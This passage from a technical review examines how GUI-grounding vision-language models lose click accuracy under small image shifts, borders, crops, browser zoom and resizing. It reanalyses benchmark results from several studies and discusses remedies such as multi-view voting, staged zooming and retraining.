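| Copies shifted by whole pixels | 4 | 53.22 | 82.8 |
| Phase Marginalization, 2 phases | 2 | 53.22 | 44.1 |
| Phase Marginalization, 4 phases | 4 | 53.53 | 87.5 |
| Phase Marginalization, 16 phases | 16 | 53.58 | 347.2 |

Four phases add 0.63 points but take about four times the computing time, and ordinary shifted copies already provide half of that gain. The remaining 0.31 points are not much more than the 0.22 points that separate the two ordinary methods, so this one dataset is weak evidence that the choice of offsets matters. The older DINOv2 encoder improved more, gaining 1.4 points on ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, while its accuracy at matching the same point in two photographs rose from 24.4 to 28.2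 percent.

Ercan's scores are also averages, and they don't show how often a pixel's label changes when the image moves. Averaging over four grids should reduce such changes but can't eliminate them. With 16-pixel patches, an eight-pixel shift only reorders the four grids, apart from edge effects, but a one-pixel shift produces four entirely different grids.

Averaging the patch vectors before the first attention layer would take much less computation, because the rest of the network would run only once. Ercan tried this on a related task, with a network trained on scenes from a video game and tested on Cityscapes. Mean IoU fell from 51.9 to 44.5, whereas averaging the final scores raised it to 52.8.

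*PPOM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to versions of CLIP adapted by prompt tuning, which trains a few additional inputs and leaves the network unchanged. It evaluates nine copies of each image, the original and eight shifted by half a patch horizontally, vertically or diagonally. The original counts for a quarter of the result, as do the two horizontal copies together, the two vertical copies together and the four diagonal copies together.

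Across 11 image collections, this raised the average score of four prompt-tuning methods by 0.5 to 0.6 points. The score combines accuracy on the categories used in tuning with accuracy on new ones. With the best of the four methods, a plain average of all nine copies raised the score by 0.3 points, and the weighted average raised it by 0.6. The unmodified model mislabeled one example image at 13 of 16 horizontal shifts, while the averaged version labeled it correctly at all 16.

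The weighting may simply compensate for repeated phases. CLIP's patches here are 16 pixels wide, so shifts of eight pixels to the left and to the right differ by exactly one patch and produce the same phase. The nine copies therefore cover only four phases, the same ones that Ercan uses, and the weighting gives each phase an equal share. Four passes would cover these phases with less than half the computation, but Wang and colleagues don't report that version. They describe their method as computationally light because it added 11 minutes to a job in which tuning took nearly two hours, but a deployed model would have to run nine passes on every image.

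### What it would take in a deployed VLM

VLM developers rarely design an image encoder from scratch. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes how they frequently connect a pretrained vision transformer or CLIP-style network to the language model. Switching to a polyphase or alias-free encoder would mean repeating that pretraining, with about seven times the usual compute if the alias-free ratio held at larger scale. The language model would also need further training, because it was trained on the old encoder's vectors.

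A redesigned encoder would also have to handle the merging of patches into visual tokens. In Qwen2.5-VL, these tokens are 28 pixels wide, so a polyphase method would have to choose among 28 × 28 = 784 grids. It would then have to pass its choice to the rest of the model, or clicks could be off by up to 27 pixels, more than the width of a checkbox.

The more serious conflict concerns location. Cui and colleagues' experiments with mirrored codes suggest that several VLMs rely on the encoder's position codes to tell where things are. The Alias-Free ViT and Ding and colleagues' design omit these codes because they break equivariance. A VLM built on such an encoder would have to get location from the language model's own position numbers. A retrained model might learn to do this, but nobody has tested it with any of these encoders.

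Averaging avoids retraining, but it adds time, and how much depends on the stage at which it happens. If the encoder accounts for a share e of the response time, running it K times in sequence multiplies the total time by 1 + (K − 1)e. At a share of 10 percent, four passes would make the response 30 percent slower. But Ercan and Wang and colleagues average final scores, which for a VLM means running the whole model four or nine times. Averaging also doesn't suit clicks, because the mean of two clicks on different buttons may lie on neither, so methods for agents that use several cropped screenshots use voting instead. Averaging the visual tokens between the encoder and the language model would take less computation. However, a shift of half a patch doesn't line up with whole tokens, so the software would have to interpolate between them, and the language model wasn't trained on such blends.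 The poor result of averaging too early is a reason to test this approach before using it.

No developer is known to have used any of these repairs in a VLM released in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their encoder designs, so they may have trained for stability without disclosing it, but their documentation still describes a fixed grid.

The closest published case is a model that NVIDIA released in April 2026. Its documentation, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni 30B A3B Reasoning BF16* (2026), lists operating graphical interfaces and browsers among the intended uses and identifies its encoder as C-RADIOv4-H. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) describes training this encoder to imitate three others, including SigLIP2, which is also the basis of Qwen3-VL's encoder. During training, the new encoder and each of the three receive differently shifted crops of the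 same image, and the training compares their outputs only at points that both crops contain.

The method was meant to keep the new encoder from copying noise that always appears in the same places in the older encoders' output, such as along the borders. Ranzinger and colleagues call it shift equivariant, but they move the crops by whole patches wherever possible to avoid interpolation. The training therefore hardly ever compares outputs at two different phases, and they published no tests with shifts of a few pixels.

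## A 28-pixel border around a screenshot

The tests of redesigned encoders counted labels, but Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured clicks in *MVP*. They asked a model to find an element in a screenshot, then added a 28-pixel border to the image and asked again. The model, GTA1-7B, only locates elements on the screen and relies on a separate planner to choose what to click. Across 1,581 screenshots, the border moved the model's clicks by 193 pixels on average.

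GTA1-7B clicked correctly on 49.8 percent of the original screenshots. Adding the border changed 7.3 percent of its clicks from right to wrong and 7.8 percent from wrong to right, so 15.1 percent flipped but accuracy rose by only half a point. For 57.5 percent of the items, the model clicked correctly on at least one of the two versions.

Zhang and colleagues describe the 7.3 percent as a share of the originally correct predictions and the 7.8 percent as a share of the originally wrong ones. The numbers add up only if both are shares of all items, since 49.8 plus 7.8 is 57.6, which matches the 57.5 apart from rounding. The border therefore made about one in seven of the originally correct clicks wrong. Worst-case accuracy over the two versions was about 42.5 percent.

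The average of 193 pixels does not describe a typical click. It would be the same if 15 percent of the clicks had jumped 1,290 pixels and the rest had not moved. The flips suggest something like this, with many clicks hardly moving and some landing on a different part of the screen.

### Small targets on large screens

The screenshots come from ScreenSpot-Pro, the benchmark on which the coordinate markers described earlier raised Qwen2.5-VL's score. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) built it because older tests were too easy. Its predecessor, ScreenSpot, used screenshots cropped to part of the screen, where targets covered 2.01 percent of the image on average. In ScreenSpot-Pro the average is 0.07 percent, equivalent to a square about 76 pixels wide on a 3840×2160 display or 38 pixels wide on a 1920×1080 display.

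People with at least five years' experience of programs such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB recorded the tasks during their normal work. They pressed a shortcut key to freeze the screen, drew a box around the target element and immediately wrote the instruction. At least two annotators then checked each item. Li and colleagues preferred screens larger than 1920×1080, switched off display scaling, which would have enlarged the buttons, and captured both monitors when someone used two. About 63 percent of the targets contain text, and the rest are icons without text.

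When the benchmark appeared in January 2025, the best model that could find elements unaided scored 18.9 percent. *ScaleDiag* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.1 percent for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on full screenshots. Icons remain much harder to hit than text. Qwen3.5-27B hit 82.4 percent of the text targets and 50.2 percent of the icons, and *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025) reports 65.5 and 25.2 percent for GTA1-7B.

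Zhang and colleagues found that the distance between the two clicks grew with the resolution of the screenshot and shrank with the size of the target. The first result partly follows from measuring distance in pixels, because a jump across half the screen is 1,920 pixels on a 3,840-pixel-wide display and 960 on one half as wide. The second is easier to believe, because if several small icons are about equally likely choices, a slight change may be enough to switch the model from one to another.

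### One visual token to the right and one down

A 28-pixel border is exactly as wide as one visual token in Qwen2.5-VL, the model from which GTA1-7B descends. Savarese and colleagues trained GTA1-7B from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, rewarding it for clicks inside the target, and the example code on its Hugging Face download page, *GTA1 7B*, runs it with the Qwen2.5-VL software. If the border moves everything by one whole token, each patch should contain nearly the same pixels as before.

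Whether it does depends on how the software resizes the image. The code in MaxText, an open library that reimplements the Qwen preprocessing, rounds each side to the nearest multiple of the token width. It shrinks the image further only if the result exceeds a pixel limit. The GTA1-7B example code sets the limit at 4096×2160, or 8,847,360 pixels, and Savarese and colleagues trained with a limit of 12,356,789. For a 3840×2160 screen with a border on all four sides, the rule gives:

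| | Original screenshot | With border |
|---|---|---|
| Size in pixels | 3840×2160 | 3896×2216 |
| Size after rounding | 3836×2156 | 3892×2212 |
| Total pixels after rounding | 8,270,416 | 8,609,104 |
| Visual tokens | 137×77 = 10,549 | 139×79 = 10,981 |
| Where the screen point (2000, 1000) ends up | (1997.92, 998.15) | (2025.92, 1026.14) |

Both versions fit under the limit, and the point moves 28.00 pixels both across and down. Anywhere on this screen, the shift is within 0.05 pixels of 28. On a 1920×1080 screen, coarser rounding can increase the difference to 0.3 pixels. So the patch-grid phase stays almost the same, and resampling changes pixel values only slightly. A border on one side would move the content along one axis or not at all, and the phase would be equally stable.

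This calculation is based on published code. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss the patch grid or give the pixel limit they used. The calculation would not hold for screenshots above that limit. For example, two 3840×2160 monitors side by side produce a 7680×2160 screenshot, which the example code shrinks to 5600×1568. With the border added, the code shrinks it to 5544×1568, so a button near the right edge moves 68 pixels to the left instead of 28 to the right. But for most single screens, the calculation suggests that something other than patch-grid phase causes most of the flips.

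With the border added, the encoder receives 432 extra tokens of plain border. The image height and width stated in GTA1-7B's instructions also change, and the correct answer becomes a different number, sometimes with a different first digit.

Qwen2.5-VL's encoder also has a coarser grid. In most of its layers, a patch attends only to patches in the same window of 8×8 patches, 112 pixels a side. A 28-pixel border shifts the screenshot by a quarter of a window, so many elements end up in windows with different neighbors. An icon and its label that shared a window may be split between two. The rotary position codes probably matter less, because the border doesn't change the distances between patches.

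Zhang and colleagues attribute the instability to the difficulty of turning visual tokens into digits, and to training data with too few large screenshots and small targets. This is plausible but untested. Testing different borders could separate the explanations. A 112-pixel border would keep the windows aligned as well as the patches. A border on only the right and bottom would not move the content or change the correct answer. A 5-pixel border would show how much misalignment with the patch grid adds to the instability.

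### Whether chance could explain the flips

Zhang and colleagues do not give decoding settings for the border test or say whether they ran the unaltered screenshots twice, so random sampling may have caused some of the flips.

Liu and colleagues asked four models for eight randomly sampled answers to each of 2,500 items from five benchmarks, and 23.1 percent of the items received both right and wrong answers. If m of the eight answers are right, two of them picked at random differ in correctness with probability m(8 − m)/28, which is between 25 and 57 percent for the mixed items. Randomness alone would therefore flip between 6 and 13 percent of results from one attempt to the next. These were other models on mostly easier benchmarks, but the top of that range is uncomfortably close to 15.1 percent.

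The example code for GTA1-7B turns off random sampling. Zhang and colleagues probably ran the model that way too, because they say that their prompts follow the models' official code, and their result of 49.8 percent is close to the 50.1 percent that Savarese and colleagues report. If so, the border caused the flips. Running the unbordered screenshots a second time would have been an easy way to check.

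### Several crops and a vote

A model that is right on one of two nearly identical images evidently has the ability to find the target, and Zhang and colleagues wanted to extract it without retraining. Their method, Multi-View Prediction (MVP), asks for the click several times on different parts of the screenshot:

1. The model processes the full screenshot and writes a click such as "(523,217)". The software records how much attention the comma in that answer pays to each visual token, using one of the later layers.
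2. It takes the 100 tokens with the most attention and draws a window of 1280×720 pixels around each.
3. It ranks the windows by how many of the 100 tokens they contain and keeps the best four, or the best two for Qwen3-VL.
4. It enlarges each window to 2560×1440 and asks the model for a click in it.
5. It converts all the clicks, including the one from the full screenshot, back to screen coordinates, groups clicks that lie within 14 pixels of a common center, and answers with the center of the largest group.

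For screenshots smaller than 1280×720, MVP uses copies with borders instead of crops.

The comma worked best of the four options Zhang and colleagues tried for selecting windows. For GTA1-7B, 83.4 percent of the windows selected using the comma contained the target, compared with 79.5 percent of those selected using the words of the instruction. When the marker that ends the answer was used instead, only 50.9 percent of the windows contained the target, and MVP's accuracy fell to 33.3 percent, below the 49.8 percent achieved with a single full screenshot. Cropping is therefore risky if the software cannot tell roughly where the target is.

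If the five clicks are (1202, 340), (1208, 344), (1205, 338), (2950, 410) and (640, 1820), the first three form a group, and MVP clicks at its center, (1205, 341). The average of all five would be (1441, 650), where there may be nothing to click. The method relies on correct clicks falling inside one small box while wrong clicks scatter across the screen.

The table shows accuracy before and after adding MVP on three benchmarks. UI-Vision covers 83 desktop applications, and OSWorld-G contains 564 tasks on a Linux desktop.

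| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | UI-Vision | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.9 → 56.1 | 22.2 → 25.6 | 61.9 → 66.8 |
| GTA1-7B | 49.8 → 61.7 | 26.5 → 30.5 | 67.5 → 68.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.0 → 65.3 | 27.2 → 31.9 | 68.8 → 72.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 55.3 → 74.0 | 36.4 → 44.1 | 71.7 → 72.0 |

Qwen3-VL-32B's gain of 18.7 points is the most impressive, but its starting score looks too low. On the full screenshots, it scored almost the same as the 8B model overall and nearly ten points worse on programming software. Liu and colleagues measured the 32B model seven points ahead, at 57.8 percent against 50.8. Some of the gain may therefore come from the crops avoiding a problem in how the 32B model handled full screenshots in this setup.

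### Magnification and voting

MVP's crops remove most of the screen and make the target larger, and its vote discards stray clicks. Zhang and colleagues tested GTA1-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro with parts of the method switched off, which gives a rough estimate of how much each part contributes.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One full screenshot | 49.8% |
| Four enlarged crops, average of the clicks | 46.6% |
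| Four enlarged crops, one click picked at random | 55.7% |
| Four full-size copies with borders, vote | 57.3% |
| Four crops without enlargement, vote | 59.1% |
| Four enlarged crops, vote | 61.7% |

Picking one click at random gains 5.9 points, all from better views, and voting adds another 6.0. Voting over bordered copies, which are not magnified, gains 7.5 points, and replacing those copies with enlarged crops adds 4.4. By either comparison, about half of the total 11.9-point gain comes from the vote, and perhaps a little more. Enlarging the crops contributes 2.6 points, so the rest of their benefit comes from having less on the screen to confuse the model.

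The 7.5-point gain from bordered copies is surprising because Liu and colleagues found little or no gain from a similar method. They also chose the click closest to all the others, but from eight answers to the same unaltered image. This changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points, although at least one of the eight clicks was right for 5.1 to 11.0 percent more items than the model's single best answer. The right click often appeared only once or twice among the eight, too rarely to be chosen.

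Repeated guesses at one image may share the same mistake, while adding a border may change the input enough to avoid it. If so, small shifts are an easy way to get second opinions, and voting works because of the same instability that makes a single click unreliable. This would also be evidence that random decoding doesn't cause the flips, since voting over randomly sampled answers gained nothing. But the two teams used different models, rules for choosing an answer and mixtures of benchmarks, and nobody has compared bordered copies with repeated answers on the same model.

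The vote also stops improving as more crops are added. For GTA1-7B, accuracy was 61.0 percent with two crops, 61.7 with four and 60.6 with ten, even though the share of items with at least one correct click rose from 69.0 to 73.0 percent. Zhang and colleagues explain that the clicks from extra crops tend to gather at a few fixed positions. That weakens their assumption that wrong clicks scatter, because a wrong position that attracts clicks from several crops can win the vote. MVP's choice of windows probably makes this worse. Windows centered on neighboring tokens contain nearly the same 100 attention points, so the four best ones are likely to overlap heavily and amount to small crop shifts of a single view.

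To close the gap, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to choose among the candidate clicks, marked as numbered dots on the screenshot. It scored 62.8 percent for GTA1-7B, a point better than the vote, and 65.3 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B, slightly worse than the vote's 65.5. Choosing the right candidate seems to be nearly as hard as finding the target.

Liu and colleagues also measured the effect of magnification alone. They centered each crop on the true target, so that it was always included, and kept between 50 and 3 percent of the screen's area. Cropping corrected 24.1 percent of the errors on full screenshots and made 1.3 percent of the right answers wrong. For a model that starts at 50 percent accuracy, this would mean a gain of about 11 percentage points. That figure is optimistic because the crops were placed using the target's true location, and the target usually sat in the middle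 of the crop, where a model might click by default.

In their results, accuracy usually peaked when the crop kept 6 to 25 percent of the screen and fell when it kept less. Among the errors that cropping corrected, the target typically needed to fill only 0.32 percent of the view. Cropping hurt accuracy once the target filled more than about 5 percent, because it removed the surroundings that identify an element. MVP's 1280×720 window keeps 11 percent of a 3840×2160 screen, well within the 6 to 25 percent range.

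### Why smaller screens gain less

On OSWorld-G, MVP gained between 0.3 and 4.9 points. Zhang and colleagues point to the resolution, since these screenshots are 1280×720 or 1920×1080 pixels and clicks at those sizes were already more stable. Window size also matters. A 1280×720 crop covers 44 percent of a 1920×1080 screen, well above the 6 to 25 percent that worked best for Liu and colleagues, so it removes less clutter.

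GTA1-7B missed about a third of the OSWorld-G targets, so a lack of errors to correct doesn't explain the small gains there. MVP recovered only 4 percent of those misses, compared with 24 percent of the misses on ScreenSpot-Pro. The smallest gain, 0.3 points, is about two of the 564 tasks and could easily be chance.

MVP's gain of only 3.4 to 7.7 points on UI-Vision is harder to explain. The models missed most of the benchmark's targets, and it was one of the two benchmarks on which Liu and colleagues' perfectly centered crops helped most. The models' attention may often have been on the wrong part of the screen, so that the crops left the target out. But ScreenSpot-Pro is the only benchmark on which Zhang and colleagues measured how often the crops contained the target.

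### Zooming in stages

Most other methods for small targets zoom in step by step instead of comparing several crops. Li and colleagues tried three simple versions on ScreenSpot-Pro. The first divided the screen into quarters, kept the quarter containing the model's click, and repeated. The second kept a half-width, half-height window centered on the click at each step. The third cropped once around the first click and asked the model again. Dividing into quarters has the same weakness as a patch grid, because the dividing lines are fixed. If the target is close to a line, a click a few pixels off can send the search into the wrong quarter, and later steps can't get back out.

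Zhang and colleagues call this problem error accumulation, and it affects any method that searches only inside its previous crop. If a crop leaves out the target, every later step fails, however accurate the model is. With parallel crops, a bad crop produces one wrong click, which the clicks from the other crops can override. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 18,500 examples to narrow its focus in several steps and reached 52.8 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro. MVP, which uses parallel crops, reached 56.1 percent with the same starting model and no further training.

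A wide first crop reduces the risk of cutting out the target. In *GUI-C2*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to output a click and a box around the target. If the box covers less than 3 percent of the screen, the software crops to 70 percent of the width and height around the click and asks the model again. If the new box covers less than 1.5 percent of that view, or touches its edge, the software crops once more, to half that view's width and height. On a 3840×2160 screen, the target stays in the first crop if the click is within 1,344 pixels of it horizontally and 756 vertically. The second crop allows errors of about 672 and 378 pixels. A miss of 193 pixels, the average move in the border test, would leave the target inside both crops.

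The two crops together raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 37.0 to 46.4 percent, while a single tighter crop reached 41.4 percent. Using more than two crops did not improve performance further. The software always uses the click from the last crop and cannot return to the full screen. The method can also fail before any cropping. In one example in *GUI-C2*, the model drew a large box around the wrong element, so the software clicked there without zooming in.

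Some staged methods can recover from a mistake. ScreenSeekeR, the strongest method in the ScreenSpot-Pro study, had GPT-4o name the regions where the target was likely to be, such as the panel next to a delete button. A second model, OS-Atlas-7B, searched the most promising region first, and GPT-4o checked the result. If the check failed, the search moved to the next region. This raised OS-Atlas-7B's accuracy from 18.9 to 48.1 percent but required several calls to a much larger model.

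RegionFocus, from *Visual Test-time Scaling for GUI Agent Grounding* (2025), zooms in after an agent's action fails. With it, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 61.6 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro, up from 53.3 percent. However, the agent has already made the wrong click before RegionFocus zooms in, which is acceptable if the click opened a menu but not if it deleted a file.

### What the extra views cost

MVP calls the model five times per click for GTA1-7B and three times for Qwen3-VL, instead of once. On a 3840×2160 screen, GTA1-7B uses 10,549 visual tokens for the full screenshot and 4,641 for each enlarged crop. The total is about 29,000, or 2.8 times as many as for the screenshot alone. Voting over four bordered copies would need about 53,000 and was less accurate. The model can process the crops in parallel, but only after the first call has finished, because the crops depend on the attention from that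 call.

*GUI-C2* took 3.05 seconds per click, against 1.50 for the version trained without crops. When the same model had to decide whether to crop, the time rose to 24.81 seconds and accuracy fell to 43.5 percent. Li and colleagues argue that elaborate methods like voting are poorly suited to an action as basic as a click, since a long task may require dozens of them. The argument is somewhat convincing, although their own method also doubles the time per click.

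An agent can spend extra computation only on difficult clicks. *UI-Zoomer* (2026) samples several predictions and zooms only when they disagree, using a window sized by how far apart they are. *AutoFocus* (2026) zooms into several candidate regions and combines the results, so it can recover from a bad first guess. Disagreement is an imperfect signal because a model that is confidently wrong gives the same answer each time and never triggers the zoom.

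Training can also make the model steadier without adding computation to each click. *VISTA* (2026) trains a model on several crops of the same screenshot, all of which contain the target, with the coordinates adjusted to match. On 250 training examples, each with the original view and eight random crops, the flip rate fell from 8.31 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning to 5.80 percent with *VISTA*. Accuracy in the worst view rose from 87.63 to 92.42 percent. These examples came from the training data, so the figures don't show how steady the model would be on an unfamiliar program, which is where the clicks in the border test went wrong.

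## Browser zoom and screenshot size

Zooming a browser out to 70 percent changes a page far more than adding a 28-pixel border does. Everything shrinks, most of it moves, and about twice as much of the page fits in the window. People routinely zoom out, so an agent working in someone's browser has to handle it. Wang and colleagues built GUI-Perturbed, the source of the earlier font-size figures, to measure how ordinary changes like this affect clicks.

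### One page, four renderings

They started from Mind2Web, a dataset of tasks on real websites that includes saved copies of the pages. A saved page still contains its code, so software can alter the page itself and take a new screenshot instead of distorting an old one. The team chose 390 steps, each a single action on one page, and rendered each page in four ways:

- unchanged
- restyled, with a random visual theme and the buttons in a different order
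- zoomed out to 70 percent
- with smaller text, at 80 percent of the original font size but at least 11 pixels

They checked every step by hand and dropped it unless all four renderings had a correct target box and an unambiguous instruction.

Each page came with two instructions. A direct instruction names the target, as in "Click on 'Submit' button". A relational instruction names a neighbor, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". The software wrote relational instructions by finding the clickable element nearest to the target and noting which side of it the target was on.

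The team tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B, GTA1-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model from which the other two are derived. Each model answered every instruction both with and without writing out its reasoning first. For each kind of alteration, this gives 12 comparisons with the unchanged pages, or 4,680 matched pairs of clicks.

### Flips that cancel and flips that add up

| Change to the page | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flip rate | Net accuracy change |
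|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom to 70 percent | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | −5.2 points |
| Restyling | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | −1.2 points |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | −0.7 points |

Zooming and restyling changed the outcome of nearly the same share of clicks, but zooming made twice as many clicks worse as better. Wang and colleagues checked whether such an imbalance could be chance with McNemar's test, which ignores unchanged pairs and compares the split among the rest with what coin tosses would produce. Zooming had a significant effect in 9 of the 12 comparisons, restyling in one, and smaller text in none.

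The team concludes that the net effect of restyling is indistinguishable from zero, but a small loss is also possible. Restyling lowered accuracy in five of the six combinations of model and instruction type. If the 698 flips were coin tosses, about 349 would go each way, and 378 in one direction would be slightly more than two standard deviations above that. But the flips aren't independent, because the same 390 steps recur across three related models, so this is weak evidence of a loss.

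Zooming and restyling a page have more similar effects when measured by worst-case accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the model clicks correctly on both the unchanged and the altered page. On average, the models clicked correctly on 69.4 percent of the unchanged pages. Their worst-case accuracy was 59.1 percent with zooming and 61.4 percent with restyling. Wang and colleagues tried only one style per step, so the restyling figure would probably be lower against a hostile designer who could try many.

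Some of the flips may be due to randomness in the models' answers. Wang and colleagues report the zoom results for the unmodified UI-TARS-1.5 in two places, once as 169 clicks worse and 79 better and once as 162 and 76, which suggests that two runs gave slightly different results. But randomness would produce flips in both directions, so it can't explain why zoom made about twice as many clicks worse as better.

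### What the zoom cost each model

The table shows the share of correct clicks, averaged over answers with and without reasoning. The 95 percent confidence intervals are in parentheses.

| Model and instruction | Unchanged page | Zoom to 70 percent | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B, direct | 92.8% (90.3–95.3) | 89.2% (86.0–92.2) | 3.6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, direct | 91.0% (88.1–93.8) | 84.9% (81.3–88.3) | 6.2 |
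| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct | 86.9% (83.6–90.0) | 83.6% (79.9–87.2) | 3.3 |
| GTA1-7B, relational | 65.8% (61.0–70.4) | 57.8% (52.9–62.7) | 7.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, relational | 35.0% (30.4–39.7) | 29.6% (25.0–34.2) | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, relational | 45.0% (40.1–49.9) | 40.1% (35.3–45.0) | 4.9 |

All the drops except Qwen2.5-VL's on direct instructions are statistically significant, even though the intervals overlap in most rows. The intervals treat the two accuracies as separate measurements, while McNemar's test compares the same step before and after. For UI-TARS-1.5 with direct instructions, about 51 of the 390 clicks changed outcome, roughly 38 from correct to incorrect and 13 from incorrect to correct. A split this uneven would be very rare if both directions were equally likely.

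Changing the instruction had a much larger effect than changing the page. On unchanged pages, relational instructions lowered accuracy by 27 points for GTA1, 42 for Qwen2.5-VL and 56 for UI-TARS-1.5. One such instruction was to click the link to the left of "Side effects". The model correctly identified that link, "Interactions", in its written reasoning but clicked a link on the right. Writing out the reasoning narrowed UI-TARS-1.5's gap between the two kinds of instruction from 63.3 to 48.7 points. GTA1 did worse with reasoning in every condition.

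The zoom also flipped more clicks with relational instructions (16 to 22 percent, depending on the model) than with direct ones (10 to 13 percent). But the pipeline picks the neighboring element after altering the page. If the nearest neighbor changes, so does the relational instruction, which could flip the click by itself. The results with direct instructions are therefore a cleaner measure of the zoom's effect.

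### Memorized positions or smaller targets

Wang and colleagues think the zoom hurts performance because models memorize where things usually appear on a page at normal size. They report seeing models click on whatever element was now in the target's old position, but don't count how often this happened.

The simplest alternative explanation is that targets are smaller, so an aiming error that still hits a button at full size may miss it at 70 percent zoom.

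The two explanations predict different mistakes. If the page shrinks toward its top left corner, a button at (1000, 500) moves to (700, 350). A model that relies on memory should click near (1000, 500), while one that aims imprecisely should narrowly miss (700, 350). A plot of where the wrong clicks landed would help settle the question. Wang and colleagues computed distances from the target, but say only that these added nothing to the accuracy figures.

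The results on restyled pages are evidence against the model relying on memorized button positions. Restyling changed the order of the buttons, which should mislead a model that clicks where it remembers a button being, but it lowered accuracy by only about a quarter as much as zooming did. This evidence is not conclusive, because the reordering may often have moved buttons only a short distance.

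Target size probably doesn't fully explain the effect of zooming out either. Relative to the unchanged page, zooming out reduced correct clicks by 4 to 7 percent with direct instructions and by 11 to 15 percent with relational ones, although the targets were the same. With a relational instruction, the model has to find two elements instead of one, and a zoomed-out window can show more elements that look like either of them. Small text may also make the task harder. The smaller-text rendering doesn't rule this out, because it kept letters at 11 pixels or more, while zooming to 70 percent shrinks 14-pixel text to about 10 pixels.

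Outside evidence favors the size explanation. Anthropic reports that Claude models click less accurately on smaller targets, and that even a modest increase in target size improves reliability disproportionately. It suggests zooming the browser in, among other measures. The most informative next step would be to test the three models at 130 percent zoom. Accuracy should fall, as it did at 70 percent, if the models rely on memorized positions, but rise if target size matters most.

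### Training on altered pages

If the models had seen too few zoomed pages, training on more of them might help. Wang and colleagues tried this with UI-TARS-1.5, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the network's weights fixed and trains a small correction to some of them. For a block of 1,000×1,000 weights, a rank-8 correction is made of two thin matrices with 16,000 numbers in total, instead of a million. The corrections they trained had 0.042 percent as many numbers as the model.

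Training on 6,500 altered pages did not improve the model, whether the pages were restyled, shown with smaller text or zoom, or drawn from a set with all three alterations. In each case, average accuracy on unchanged pages went from 63.3 to 63.1 percent. The set that included zoomed pages did not reduce the effect of zoom, which lowered accuracy with direct instructions by 5.6 points before training and 5.8 points after. A larger set of about 25,000 pages lowered accuracy on unchanged pages to 61.4 percent, and lowered accuracy on the desktop part of ScreenSpot-v2, a standard clicking benchmark, by about six points. Training on 25,000 real screenshots from other datasets didn't help either.

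Wang and colleagues conclude that the training method is the bottleneck and note that they tried only a very light version of it. Their data may also be part of the problem. Only one in eight renderings in the large set was zoomed, and filtering by a stronger model may have removed the hardest examples.

GTA1 is far more accurate than UI-TARS-1.5, which suggests that reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind GTA1, is a better method. But GTA1 was no steadier under zoom. For each model, zooming turned 169 clicks from right to wrong and 79 from wrong to right. VISTA, which applies reinforcement learning to several crops of the same screenshot, lowered the flip rate. Neither experiment tested training on zoomed pages with reinforcement learning.

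### Shrinking the whole image

Browser zoom changes the page before the software takes the screenshot. The software can also shrink the finished screenshot, which keeps the layout but removes detail. *Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how image size affects the answers of eight VLMs. Its 1,200 questions about large images come from 13 existing benchmarks and exclude any that two strong models could both answer without seeing the image. The benchmark shrinks each image to 12 sizes, with the longer side running from 112 to 1,344 pixels in steps of 112.

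Besides average accuracy, they used three measures. Spearman's correlation shows how consistently accuracy rises with size, and equals 1 if it never falls. Absolute continuous error (ACE) adds up the changes in accuracy between neighboring sizes, counting rises and falls alike:

ACE = |a₂ − a₁| + |a₃ − a₂| + … + |a₁₂ − a₁₁|

where a₁ is the accuracy at the smallest size and a₁₂ the accuracy at the largest. Relative continuous error (RCE) is ACE divided by average accuracy. The table gives accuracy at four of the sizes and ACE in percentage points. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, adds up only the falls.

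| Model | 112 px | 448 px | 784 px | 1,344 px | ACE | Total of the falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.0% | 57.1% | 59.2% | 59.5% | 20.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 51.0% | 54.8% | 56.7% | 15.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.2% | 53.2% | 58.2% | 59.9% | 29.9 | 3.1 |
| Kimi-VL | 36.9% | 51.2% | 54.7% | 57.3% | 22.6 | 1.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.0% | 51.5% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 15.9 | 2.1 |
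| InternVL2.5 | 40.3% | 53.3% | 55.3% | 55.6% | 17.0 | 0.9 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 36.3% | 50.3% | 54.0% | 58.5% | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 33.3% | 38.0% | 39.6% | 40.4% | 10.9 | 1.9 |

Li and colleagues describe a pervasive lack of robustness and call Qwen2.5-VL the least stable model because it has the highest ACE. But most of that score reflects steady improvement as images get larger. ACE equals the overall gain in accuracy from the smallest size to the largest plus twice the total of the falls, which for Qwen2.5-VL is 23.7 + 2 × 3.1 = 29.9. MiniCPM-o 2.6 has the third-highest ACE even though its accuracy never falls as images get larger. The falls in accuracy are small, and with 1,200 questions, a change of one or two points between neighboring sizes could be chance.

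*Res-Bench* shows that the effect of image size depends on the task. For questions about the overall scene, a straight line fitted to the accuracies gives a loss of about one point when an image is halved from 1,344 to 672 pixels. For reading text, the loss is 25 points. The line is only an approximation, because accuracy collapses below some size and levels off above it. Still, a screenshot is mostly text, so an agent's software can't shrink it much without losing accuracy. *Res-Bench* reports only averages, not flip rates.

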